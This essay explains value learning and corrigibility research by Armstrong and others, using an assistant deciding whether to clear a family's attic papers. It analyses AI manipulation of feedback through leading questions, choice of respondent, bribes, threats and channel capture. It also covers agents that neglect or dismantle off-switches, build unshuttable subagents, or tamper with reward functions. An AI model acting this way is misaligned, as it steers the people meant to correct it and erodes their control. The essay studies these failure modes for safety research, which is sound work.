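# Why an AI that cannot manipulate its value learning may stop asking what people want

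## Why learning values differs from learning facts

Value learning is an approach to building artificial agents in which the designers do not write down what the agent should value but let it learn this from people. Human values are very hard to state in full, and a capable agent that pursues a faulty statement of them could do serious harm. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, suggested the form that Armstrong and others have since studied. His agent has a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every way the world might turn out (higher is better), and a probability for each candidate that it is the correct one. As the agent sees more, the probabilities shift. A value learner, then, is an agent that acts on a utility or reward function it is still learning from people. (A reward function does a similar job in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns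 by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can.)

Designers usually have a system learn its reward function at one stage and optimise for it at another. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that do both at once, throughout their operation. Such an agent's actions can change the feedback people give it, just as they can change other parts of the world.

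Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the agent's decision rule as a formula. With slightly different letters, the agent picks the action a that maximises

Σₛ P(s | e, a) × Σᵤ P(u is correct | s) × u(s)

where s runs over the possible worlds, u over the candidate utility functions, and e is the evidence so far. In words: the agent looks at each world its action might lead to, weighs it by how likely the action makes it, and scores it by whichever utility functions would be correct in that world. The post *Value learners & wireheading* has a harmless case, a drone that must bring someone a sandwich either at home or at work. The correct utility function depends on where the person is, and on finding out, the drone should update.

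The action a enters this formula only through the probabilities of the worlds, but it affects the score in two ways. It changes what happens, and it can change which utility function counts as correct. Unlike the drone, an agent that learns by asking questions has an obvious use for the second effect.

### The agent's stake in the answer

Someone who wants to know whether it will rain gains nothing by bribing the forecaster to say that it won't. In the standard theory, a rational agent also has no reason to avoid free evidence about facts, because I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such evidence cannot lower its expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) explains that the theorem needs several conditions, including that the agent's acts do not alter the probabilities of the states it is unsure about. A value learner that can influence which values turn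 out correct breaks that condition. The paper proves a counterpart for values, in which an agent gains by pausing to refine them, but that agent is working out more exactly what it already cares about. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot expect, on average, to value an option more or less after refinement than it does now. An agent that can steer its own value learning can expect such a change.

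*Reward function learning* (2018), a pair of posts by Armstrong, illustrates the difference with two kinds of list. An agent may look up what is right on a list it can only read, or on one it can also write to. Asking the programmer is an example of the second. Armstrong adds that a read-only list can easily become writable as the agent grows more powerful.

Armstrong argues that the agent would want to write on the list because it already has values when the lesson starts, and it judges the lesson by them. Removing those values first would not help, since an agent without values has no motive to do anything, including learn. A capable agent also has a model of the people it deals with, so before it asks "Should I do A?", it has some expectation of whether they will say yes and can decide what to do about that.

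An AI that learns values by asking people can choose whom to ask and which questions to leave out. It can ask when the respondent is tired or unusually alert, whichever suits its goals, and it can word the question ambiguously or in a leading way. Armstrong gives the example of the trolley problem. People react differently to pulling a lever that sends a train into one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from simple examples could therefore pick the one that generalises in the direction it prefers. The most extreme methods are bribes, threats and taking over the communication channel. Many of the milder methods involve no false statement, so a rule against lying would not prevent them.

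A reader of the second 2018 post objected that this is a serious problem only if the agent models how its actions change the feedback people are likely to give, and that designers could keep value learning separate from acting. Armstrong replied that a prior and a rule for updating beliefs about preferences are just another learning process, and that he saw no reason why the agent couldn't influence that one too. The reader was right that the temptation requires some ability to predict answers, but it is less clear that anyone can withhold this ability from an agent that is good at dealing with people.

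An example from the same posts shows an extreme case of this conflict. A household robot starts out thinking its job is equally likely to be cooking or washing. Cooking the two pizzas nearby is worth 1 under the cooking function, and washing away the one splash of mud is worth 0.5 under the washing function. Both functions deduct 0.05 for each further turn the robot stays active. A pair of levers determines the robot's job, and the robot can push them. By its own calculation, its best plan is to cook the pizzas, then go to the "cooking" lever, push it and switch off, for a total of 0.8.

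If the robot had cooked the pizzas and switched off at once, it would have scored 0.95 under the cooking function and lost only 0.05, instead of 0.2, under the washing function. The trip to the lever is therefore a waste under either function. The robot makes the trip anyway, "learning" what its job was after doing it, because otherwise half the weight stays on washing and the pizzas earn only half credit.

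### The family's papers

An even simpler case lets us put numbers on the two motives, the wish to know and the wish to steer. An assistant must either keep the old papers in a family's attic or clear them out, which nobody can undo. The assistant considers two utility functions, v, on which the papers matter to the family, and w, on which they are clutter and the family would like the space. Let p = 0.5 be the assistant's probability that v is correct. Armstrong chose the four payoffs to illustrate this same conflict, but the family and its attic are an addition.

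| | Score under v | Score under w | Expected score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the papers | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Clear them out | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |

If the assistant acts without asking, it clears the attic, because 0.5 is higher than 0.25. Suppose instead that it can ask the family first without lowering its score, and that the family's answer is honest and settles the matter. The family is equally likely to say "keep", in which case the assistant scores 1, or "clear", in which case it scores 3. Before asking, the assistant therefore expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

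Third, the assistant may know a way to phrase the question that always gets the answer "clear". If the answer determines which utility function is correct, regardless of how the assistant got it, then phrasing the question this way guarantees that w is correct. The assistant then clears the attic and scores 3.

The information incentive is the gain an agent expects from learning more about the correct values before it acts. Here it is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The manipulation incentive is the extra gain it expects, compared with asking honestly, from changing which values it ends up with. Here it is 3 − 2 = 1.

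The manipulating assistant gets its extra 1 from the standard it uses to score the result, not from anything about the attic or the family's wishes. It clears the attic whatever the family wanted, as does the assistant that never asks. Judged by the probabilities the assistant started with, clearing the attic is worth 0.5 in both cases, but the manipulating assistant scores it at 3. The incentive to manipulate exists because the best available score is 3 under w and only 1 under v, so an assistant that can choose its standard chooses w.

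The two incentives can move in opposite directions. Suppose the assistant is fairly sure that the papers matter (p = 0.9). If it doesn't ask, it keeps them, for an expected value of 0.85. Asking honestly raises the expected value to 1.2, so the information incentive shrinks to 0.35, while the manipulation incentive grows to 1.8. As the assistant understands the family better, it gains less from hearing the truth and more from getting a different answer.

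The figure of 2 for honest asking also assumes that the assistant scores each future by the values it will hold then. An easy mistake is to have it score everything by its present half-and-half mixture instead. Asking then leads half the time to keeping, worth 0.25 on the mixture, and half the time to clearing, worth 0.5. The average is 0.375, less than the 0.5 from clearing the attic straight away, so the assistant does not ask. Armstrong calls this mistake the naive Cake or Death problem, after an Eddie Izzard sketch. In his version, the agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths and does not know which of the two is good. The agent values asking at 1 and not asking at 1.5.

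Correcting the mistake does not always make the agent ask. Suppose Armstrong's agent has worked out that people would answer "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and causing three deaths has an expected score of 1.5, so it deliberately stays ignorant. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, the same agent would scheme to have someone confirm that cake is good.

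The example assumes that the family has an honest answer to give, but real families may not have one. Armstrong remarks in the 2018 discussion that when an AI asks people about their preferences, the AI learns something, the people learn something about themselves, and they also form new preferences. He thinks the last of these is unavoidable because human preferences are so incomplete and contradictory, and it also gives the AI an opening to manipulate them. A family that has not thought about its attic in twenty years may have no answer until somebody asks, and the wording of the question may well decide what they say.

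### Removing one incentive without the other

Most of the technical work is about the incentive to manipulate, and two terms recur in it. A learning process is unriggable ("unbiased" in older posts) if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. Armstrong's *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) explains more plainly that in an uninfluenceable process, learning about values is just learning objective facts about the universe, and that in an unriggable one, the agent can't push the expected probability of a value in a particular direction.

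Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose the assistant can ask either of two sisters, will treat the first reply as final, and thinks each sister equally likely to say "keep" or "clear". The process is unriggable because the choice of sister does not change the odds, but if the sisters disagree, that choice decides what happens to the papers. Finding one sister's diary would be enough to make the odds differ between them, and the assistant would then have a reason to prefer one sister to the other.

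Neither definition requires the agent to learn anything. Armstrong notes in 2018 that a process which never changes its estimate is certainly uninfluenceable. An assistant whose values stay at half v and half w, whatever anyone tells it, cannot manipulate its value learning. Its manipulation incentive and its information incentive are both zero, so it clears the attic without asking.

Nobody proposes this extreme case as a design, but serious proposals may do something similar less visibly. A fix that removes the gain of 1 may also remove the gain of 1.5, because both exist only when the assistant's expected score depends on what the family says. One well-known fix adds a compensation term, a constant that cancels whatever the agent expects to gain or lose when its values change. The agent then has no reason to force an answer, but it is not obvious why it would still want one. People who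 build a value learner need it to want answers, at least while its guesses are poor and some of its actions are irreversible.

Besides checking whether a design is safe from manipulation, one has to know whether the agent asks at all, whether it asks before it acts, and whether it aims for a true answer. The assistant with frozen values does not ask. The cooking robot works to find out what its job is, but only after the pizzas are done. Similarly, an assistant that consults the family after emptying the attic is no better than one that never consults it. The assistant that knows how to get the answer "clear" asks before it acts, but the family may still lose papers it wanted to keep.

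## The indifferent agent, which accepts new values and does not ask for them

A compensation term offsets what an agent would lose, by its current values, when those values change. Armstrong introduces the idea in a 2014 post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Somebody who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam needs to give the malaria charity only £9, because the donor still counts the £10 that now goes to Oxfam as worth £1 to the malaria charity. The donor then has no reason to seek the switch or to refuse it. With an artificial agent, the designers can compensate in utility instead of money, by adding a constant to its utility function each time its values change.

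### The update rule

The final form of the rule is in the 2015 paper in which Armstrong also described the Cake or Death problems. When an agent that maximises u receives a signal to change to v, it maximises from then on

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

where u→v is the event that the change goes through, u→u is the event that it fails and the agent keeps u for good, and C is the sum of the constants from earlier changes.

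Only v depends on what the agent does after the change, so the agent then behaves like any other agent with the utility function v. E(v | u→v) is the score it expects to reach under v. Subtracting this removes any gain from receiving values that are easy to satisfy, or any loss from receiving hard ones. E(u | u→u) is the score the agent would expect under its old values if it kept them, and adding this compensates the agent for losing that score. On average v and E(v | u→v) cancel, so the agent expects exactly what it would have expected without the change.

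To let the agent reason about a change that fails, Armstrong imagines that the signal passes through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it. The post suggests a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so in practice the signal always gets through.

In the 2014 post, Armstrong first subtracts the agent's expected score under the old function instead of the new one, then rejects this method. Suppose the new function is the old one minus 10 points in every possible world. The agent would behave the same under both functions, but the change would lower its score by 10 points, so it would resist the change. If the new function added 10 points instead, the agent would sacrifice up to 10 points of real value to bring the change about.

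Armstrong proves that, under the corrected rule, the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the change and as a pure v-maximiser afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof covers the case where the agent tries to steer towards one new utility function and away from another, which gains it nothing because the rule subtracts the expected score of whichever function arrives. It also covers the case where the agent prepares the world so that v will be easier to satisfy. This raises the score, but it raises E(v | u→v), which the rule subtracts, by the same amount.

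Before each change, the indifferent agent chooses the action with the highest expected score under its present values, assuming that the change will fail. It therefore does not time its actions around the change. Suppose an agent can raise u by x now or by y later, and the change will come in between. An agent that planned sensibly for u would act now whatever y is, because it will no longer care about u when the later chance comes. The indifferent agent acts now only if x is larger. If y is larger, it waits, and then never takes the later chance because its values have changed.

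It does not have to believe this. Armstrong had developed compensation for off-switches as an alternative to making an AI believe that nobody would ever press the button, because he thought that giving a very capable system false beliefs could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. A commenter on the 2014 post saw little difference, since an agent with altered values would act on the same implausible premise as one with altered beliefs. Armstrong replied that his agent knows the change is coming but cannot gain anything by using this knowledge. That is true, but the commenter's point matters more for the people who depend on the agent, because neither agent prepares for the change.

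### The papers under this rule

The assistant's half-and-half mixture of v and w is itself a utility function, so it can serve as u. An assistant that kept these values would clear the attic, as before, so E(u | u→u) is 0.5.

| What the assistant hears | Expected score under its values at that point | Compensation term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it clears the attic | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
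| "Keep", in time | 1 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Clear", in time | 3 | −3 + 0.5 = −2.5 | 0.5 |
| "Keep", after clearing the attic | −2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.5 |

The manipulation incentive is gone, because the assistant expects 0.5 whether it words its question fairly or words it to get the answer "clear". The information incentive, which was 1.5 without compensation, is gone too. If asking carries any penalty, say 0.01 for the time it takes, the assistant expects 0.49 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it clears the attic without asking.

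The assistant would act on an answer, but it has no reason to seek one. If the family tells it unprompted that the papers matter, it begins to maximise v − 0.5, which is 0.5 if it keeps the papers and −2.5 if it clears them, so it keeps them.

The assistant is also indifferent to whether it hears from the family before or after it clears the attic. Judged by v, an empty attic is 3 points worse than a full one, but the compensation term is 3 points higher when the correction comes late, so the two cancel out. Suppose the family will be home on Friday and is certain to say "keep". The price of hiring a van then decides whether the papers are kept. If a van is slightly cheaper today than next week, the assistant clears the attic today. If it is cheaper next week, the assistant waits, hears from the family in the meantime and never clears the attic.

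Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He says indifference requires this, although it may be undesirable. A commenter on the 2014 post compared the agent with an ideal one that treats values as it treats evidence. If that ideal agent knew it would hold w tomorrow, it would already act on w today. Armstrong agreed that an ideal moral reasoner could not predict changes in its own values. He said he couldn't guarantee this and had obtained a weaker condition, that the agent does not care about the changes.

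In a later post, *Learning values versus indifference*, Armstrong compares the two kinds of agent on a graph of expected score against p. For an ordinary value learner that is about to hear the truth about the attic, the graph is a straight line from 3 at p = 0, where it is sure of w, down to 1 at p = 1. The learner would expect a lower score without this information for every p between 0 and 1, so it wants to learn. It would also like to push p towards 0, because the line slopes. For an indifferent agent the line is flat, because the compensation keeps its expected score the same wherever p moves. Armstrong concludes that this agent has no incentive to manipulate the learning process, "but also no incentive to preserve it".

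### Nothing to gain from upkeep

A family can correct its assistant only if the means of correcting it still work. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, examines this problem for a very simple change of values, an off-switch. Its agent follows a normal utility function until somebody presses a button, then switches to a shutdown function. A compensation term makes the two cases equally good in expectation. The paper proves that the agent shuts down on command and that it will not give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. Before a press, the agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will press the button.

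Such an agent places no value on a working off-switch. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines, too, stop safely when somebody presses the button, but it won't if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. This holds even if the shutdown function gives a terrible score to machines that keep running, because the agent always chooses the action with the better expected score under its normal function, however small the advantage and however large the damage in the event of a shutdown.

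The cause is the minus sign in the compensation term. When the agent does something that will make a shutdown go badly, its expected score under the shutdown function falls. The compensation term subtracts that score, so the term rises by the same amount and the agent loses nothing. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference page on the off-switch problem, adds that an agent able to modify itself will not retain its shutdown function. Similarly, if the assistant wrote a program to empty the attic next Monday, it would have no reason to make the program stop when the family says "keep".

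Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own rule avoids this failure, though it still makes an agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Armstrong is less confident that it does. He lists as the main problems that the agent might not be motivated to preserve its machinery for updating values and that it could create subagents without any, though he says a small tweak to the framework may resolve them. He had already noticed that an indifferent AI might dismantle the wiring of its off-switch for raw materials. His own theorem seems to support the pessimistic view, because an agent that gains nothing from a change of values also loses nothing if the machinery for the change breaks down.

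Soares and colleagues also found that manipulation can return. Suppose the normal function gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the off-switch whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The compensation term would give the agent the same 10 when the arm does press, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people will press the button. Armstrong's rule looks less exposed to this because it computes the compensation at the moment of the change, when the agent already knows that the coin has landed tails and would expect 0 under its old values.

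Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reviewed these methods with later formal tools. They confirm that compensation removes the agent's reason to influence the instruction it receives. However, the agent need not make sure that the instruction is correct, and it may still build subagents that nobody can shut down. They also examine causal indifference, a repair Taylor proposed in 2016. A causally indifferent agent plans both for a world in which people tell it to shut down and for one in which they don't. It gives the two worlds fixed weights that its actions cannot change, so it has a reason to prepare for either.

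The same repair would help with the papers. If the assistant gives equal weight to the answers "keep" and "clear", leaving the papers alone until the family has spoken is worth 2 and clearing the attic first is worth 0.5, so it waits. But it still has no reason to ask, because it disregards any effect it could have on what the family says. Carey and Everitt note that causal indifference does not give an agent an incentive to inform people properly either, so the assistant might wait for the family's decision without telling them they have one to make.

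### The objection that the agent only holds still

One commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* argued that the proposal is not value learning at all, because the agent does not try to learn anything and the method "just makes the AI hold still while values are force-fed to it". The commenter also worried that an agent that does not resist its programmers might not resist a saboteur or an accident either. A later comment describes a hypothetical AI that is short of memory and replaces its utility function with one that takes up less space.

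Armstrong answered the worry about security by having the designers specify which events count as a legitimate change, such as certain types of conversation with certain people. Only these events trigger the compensation. The agent would resist any other change, for the same reason that ordinary agents protect their utility functions. This answer is good but incomplete, because it depends heavily on the designers' specification and on the people it names. If those people are corrupt or make a mistake, an agent that looks after human welfare will accept an order to care about paperclips instead. Armstrong acknowledges that the rule doesn't settle when values should change, so an agent with a stupid criterion will change its values in a stupid way.

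Armstrong's answer does not address the complaint that the agent isn't trying to learn, but he had explained that choice in the post itself. He argues that an AI that strongly desires better values is dangerous because nobody knows how it would get them. He prefers to start with an agent that has no such desire and to regulate any wish for improvement through a separate, "possibly tunable" module. In the 2015 paper, he adds that a preference for active learning would destroy the indifferent agent's balance, but that designers could estimate the size of the effect precisely. He therefore means the indifferent agent as a base to build on, so the objection counts only against using it as it stands.

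Another commenter defended the method on practical grounds. Ideally, designers would define the correct values as a fact that neither they nor the AI can affect, but nobody knows how to write such a definition safely for an early system. It is much easier to tell the system to adopt whatever values its programmers type into an input field, but the AI can affect that field. Compensation gives a system with this cruder definition some of the good behaviour of the ideal one. It stops the AI from wanting to tamper with the field, but gives it no reason to care whether anybody has typed anything there.

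### Reinforcement learners that ignore future changes

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, adapt the rule to reinforcement learning. They describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar to people with wristbands. Half of the people who come are adults, and judging by looks whether someone is an adult gives the right answer two times out of three. If the robot maximizes its reward from both jobs from the start, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Its expected reward is then 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.5 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

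Armstrong and O'Rourke then switch the robot from one reward function to the other when it moves from the door to the bar, and give it a compensating reward at that moment. The compensation cancels what the robot would gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to judging people by their looks. It never asks for identification, even though it is wrong about one person in three. This is partly because they set the penalty for a check at 1, while a guess based on looks carries an expected penalty of only 1/300. But the compensation also cancels any reason the robot might have had to get the wristbands right for its later job.

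They also note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensating reward. To make the arrangement more stable, they suggest subtracting very slightly less than the full expected reward under the new function.

An agent can behave in much the same way without any compensation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) discusses agents that judge every future they consider by their current reward function, even if they will have a different one by then. The paper traces this idea to Schmidhuber (2007). How such an agent responds to future changes in its reward function depends on whether it takes them into account when it plans.

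Their example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function directly by stepping on two other squares. A standard reinforcement learner sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

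An agent that plans with its current reward function, and accounts for how a corrected one would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks. This is the naive Cake or Death problem again. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only incentive this agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function plans as if it will always maximise the current one. Everitt and colleagues show that it then has no reason to influence the function. It does not avoid the user or tamper with the function, and it gathers diamonds as intended. The result assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, for example, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

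The good outcome on the grid depends partly on the layout. The user's square is directly below the agent's starting point, with a wall to one side, so the agent can walk over it on its way to the rocks. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there. A late correction also does little harm on the grid, because the agent can push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds, whereas the assistant cannot bring back the papers.

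Some standard algorithms may already have this property. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses which suggest that Q-learning, a widely used method, ignores such changes, while some variants of a related method, SARSA, take them into account. Arbital explains the difference for agents that people sometimes interrupt. A Q-learner rates each situation as if it would always be free to take the best action, so interruptions do not lower its ratings. SARSA learns from what actually happened, so it may come to avoid situations in which people interrupt it.

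Everitt and colleagues see a benefit as well as a drawback in the missing wish to learn. Agents that try to find out the intended reward function have a reason to seek information, which could lead them to interrogate the user by force, but an agent that ignores future changes has no such reason. Which of the related designs is preferable, they say, depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. But they also see an advantage in agents that are uncertain about the reward function and expect to learn more. These agents can plan for several possible functions at once, so they may take more care over side effects. On the grid, an agent that regards the intended function as an unknown fact, and knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, goes to the user as soon as possible.

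## The Bayesian learner, which asks when the answer would change its action

An agent that regards the right values as an unknown fact has a reason to find out what they are. Before Armstrong turns to compensation in his 2015 paper, he works out what such an agent would need to do. It judges its future acts by the values it will hold when it performs them, which avoids the naive Cake or Death problem. It also updates its beliefs about values by the rules of probability, as a Bayesian does with beliefs about facts.

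### Conservation of expected ethics

A Bayesian cannot plan to become more confident of a particular claim. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 50% chance and is about to look at a barometer. The reading may raise the estimate to 80% or lower it to 20%, but the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must be 50%. If the forecaster expected a higher average, they should have raised the estimate already.

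Armstrong wants the same to hold for values. His first attempt is

E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u)), for every utility function u and every action a

where C(u) means that u is correct. The left side is the average probability that the agent expects to give u after taking action a, and the right side is the probability it gives u now. Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics. A question about the attic may move p from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, but the assistant must think the two results equally likely.

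Later work calls this property unriggable. The indifferent agent lacks it because it may know in advance how its values will change. In his 2016 post *Learning desiderata*, Armstrong lists conservation of expected ethics separately from safe learning and notes that indifference does not achieve it.

Armstrong uses another version of Cake or Death to show that the equation is too weak. The agent can make either three of the easy option or one of the hard option. It doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easy, but it will find out before it has to choose. It thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the good option, so it plans to make three of whichever is easy, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that "the moral value is the hard one", it will make one of the hard option and score 1. The agent therefore prefers not to hear this, and it won't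 ask if asking is the only way to hear it.

The equation allows this, because the message favours neither cake nor death and the probability of each stays at 0.5. The message changes how values and facts go together. If cakes turn out to be easy, the probability that cake is good drops from 0.5 to 0. So the condition has to hold given any fact h:

E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h)

Let h be the fact that deaths are easy. The agent knows that, given h, asking would lower the probability that death is good to 0. Under the stronger condition, it must already put that probability at 0 without asking. Whether or not it asks, it will make the hard thing and expects to score 1, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

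The stronger condition also covers the example of the two sisters, where the assistant treats the first reply it gets as final. Let h be the fact that the elder would say "keep" and the younger would say "clear". Given h, asking the elder makes v correct and asking the younger makes w correct, which the condition rules out.

The weaker equation also allows worse things than a choice of sister. Armstrong's post *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016) lists several for an agent whose values depend on people's answers. The agent may ask casually, ask emphatically or not ask at all. It may also build a robot that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. In each case the average stays the same. But if h is what people would have said if left alone, the rewiring changes which values come out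 as correct, and the conditional form rules it out.

Armstrong suspects that "any fact h" may be too strong, and says the facts may need to be restricted. The attic example gives one reason. Let h be the fact that the family says "clear". This answer should settle what the family wants if the assistant asked a neutral question, but should not count as evidence if the assistant worded the question to produce it. The probability of w given h should therefore depend on what the assistant did, which the unrestricted condition does not allow. A natural restriction is to facts that the assistant cannot affect, such as what the family wanted before anybody asked. The condition is then much the same as being uninfluenceable.

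### Why a free answer cannot hurt

I. J. Good's 1967 argument about evidence shows that the Bayesian learner, unlike the indifferent agent, gains by asking even though it gains nothing by steering. Skyrms goes through the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and gives a version with a graph, which applies to the attic as follows.

For any fixed act, the expected score is a straight line in p. It is 1.5p − 0.5 for keeping the papers and 3 − 5p for clearing them out. An assistant that doesn't ask chooses the act with the higher expected score, so its best expected score, f(p), is the upper of the two lines. f(p) falls from 3 at p = 0 to about 0.31 at p = 0.54, where the lines cross, and then rises to 1 at p = 1.

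A curve made from the highest of several straight lines is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) starts from the same fact about decision problems in general.

Now suppose an answer will move p to p₁ with probability q, or to p₂ with probability 1 − q. By conservation, the average q p₁ + (1 − q) p₂ is still p. After the answer, the assistant will choose the best act for its new probability, so before asking it expects q f(p₁) + (1 − q) f(p₂). On the graph, this is the height at p of the straight line between the points at p₁ and p₂. Because f is convex,

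q f(p₁) + (1 − q) f(p₂) ≥ f(p)

so a free answer cannot lower the expected score.

At p = 0.5, an answer that settles the matter is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, as before. A cousin's remark that would move p to either 0.2 or 0.8 is worth 0.85. A remark that could move p only to 0.48 or 0.52 is worth nothing, because the assistant would clear the attic in both cases. Skyrms notes that the gain is zero only if every possible result leads to the same act, or if the agent is already certain of the result. He also reports that Frank Ramsey sketched the same argument, with a similar convex curve, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s.

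Skyrms shows that the proof holds even when the learning is described very loosely, as long as the agent's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. For a value learner, this condition is conservation of expected ethics, which Armstrong introduced to stop manipulation. It therefore also guarantees that a free answer never hurts.

Another assumption is that asking does not spoil the thing the question is about. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. An assistant that threw out a box of papers to see whether anyone minded would make the same mistake. The agent must also expect to draw the right conclusion from the answer and act sensibly on it.

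The learner must also be free to ignore the answer. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines agents that work with a range of probabilities and judge an act by its worst expected result within that range. Free information can lower the expected result such an agent can guarantee itself, but only if the agent must act on it. Something similar happens with a single probability. Suppose an assistant with p = 0.5 must obey the reply it gets, and the reply is right only half the time. Asking is then worth 0.375, less than the 0.5 it expects from clearing the attic straight away, so an assistant that must obey has a reason not to ask people whose answers it distrusts.

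In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a claim about informed decisions in general, and examines what the proof presupposes. The proof assumes, among other things, the standard theory of rational choice. In a rival theory, evidential decision theory, an agent rates an act by what performing it would be evidence for. Skyrms describes a game in which a tester, who predicts players fairly well, has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected the player to leave a visible thousand dollars alone. An evidential agent leaves the thousand. It also refuses an offer to look inside the box first, because after looking it would take the thousand too, whatever it saw, and being such a player is evidence that the box is empty. So an agent can learn flawlessly and still avoid free information because of how it makes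 decisions.

### A leading question

For an ordinary value learner, a question that always gets the answer "clear" was worth 3, because the answer made w correct. For the Bayesian learner it is worth 0.5. This learner already knows what the family will say, so the answer doesn't change p, and it clears the attic at the same even odds as before. An honest question is worth 2, so asking the leading question instead loses 1.5.

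A question that only nudges people toward one answer also loses value. Suppose that half of the families who want their papers would say "clear" when the assistant asks in a certain tone. The assistant then hears "keep" a quarter of the time and can be sure the family wants its papers. The rest of the time it hears "clear", which leaves p at one third, and clearing the attic is worth about 1.33. Before asking, it expects a score of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1.33 = 1.25. The slanted question adds 0.75 to its expected score, half as much as a neutral one.

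This gives the learner a reason to use fair wording, to ask when the family is awake and to keep the line of communication working. The indifferent agent had no such reason. But this depends on the learner knowing how its wording affects people. If it doesn't notice that its tone discourages them from saying "keep", it will treat the slanted answer as accurate.

### How far the charge of indifference applies

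The complaint about the indifferent agent was that it was passive while others supplied its values. Someone could fairly say that the Bayesian learner doesn't want to know people's values for their own sake either. Armstrong acknowledges that his agent looks for information about values only to make better decisions, and that it "has no extra desire for knowing its values". If it could not affect the world, it would not care whether its values changed. For example, if the family has already hired a firm to clear the attic and the assistant can't stop it, the assistant has no use for the family's opinion and won't ask for it.

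The Bayesian learner has a practical reason to ask. Even with the penalty of 0.01 that stopped the indifferent assistant from asking, it expects 1.99 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't.

A more serious complaint is that it may stop asking too early. The worth of an answer that settles the matter depends on p:

| p | Best act without asking | Expected score without asking | Expected score with a free answer | Worth of the answer |
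|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Clear | 2.75 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | Clear | 1.75 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Clear | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | Keep | 0.625 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | Keep | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.35 |

When the assistant would otherwise clear the attic, the answer is worth 3p points, because it has probability p of preventing a 3-point loss. If asking lowers the score by 0.2 points, the assistant asks only when p is above about 0.067. At p = 0.05 it clears the attic without asking, and one family in twenty loses papers it wanted to keep.

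Not asking is the right choice by the assistant's own figures, since asking would lower its score by 0.2 every time and the answer would raise it by only 0.15 on average. But the figures may be wrong. If losing wanted papers deserves a score of −20 instead of −2, the answer is worth 1.05 at p = 0.05, and the assistant should ask. If instead the true chance that the papers matter is 0.25, the answer is worth 0.75. The calculation cannot reveal either error, because it takes the scores and the probability as given.

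An assistant may also ask too little because it considers only its current task. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* is about how having a further decision to make affects the value of information. Suppose the family's answer would also settle what to do with a cellar full of papers, with the same scores at stake. At p = 0.05, the answer is now worth 0.3, so the assistant asks.

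### When it asks

Once the papers are gone, no answer can bring them back, so the answer has no value to the assistant. It has a reason to ask only before the irreversible act. This is the main practical difference between the assistant and the indifferent agent.

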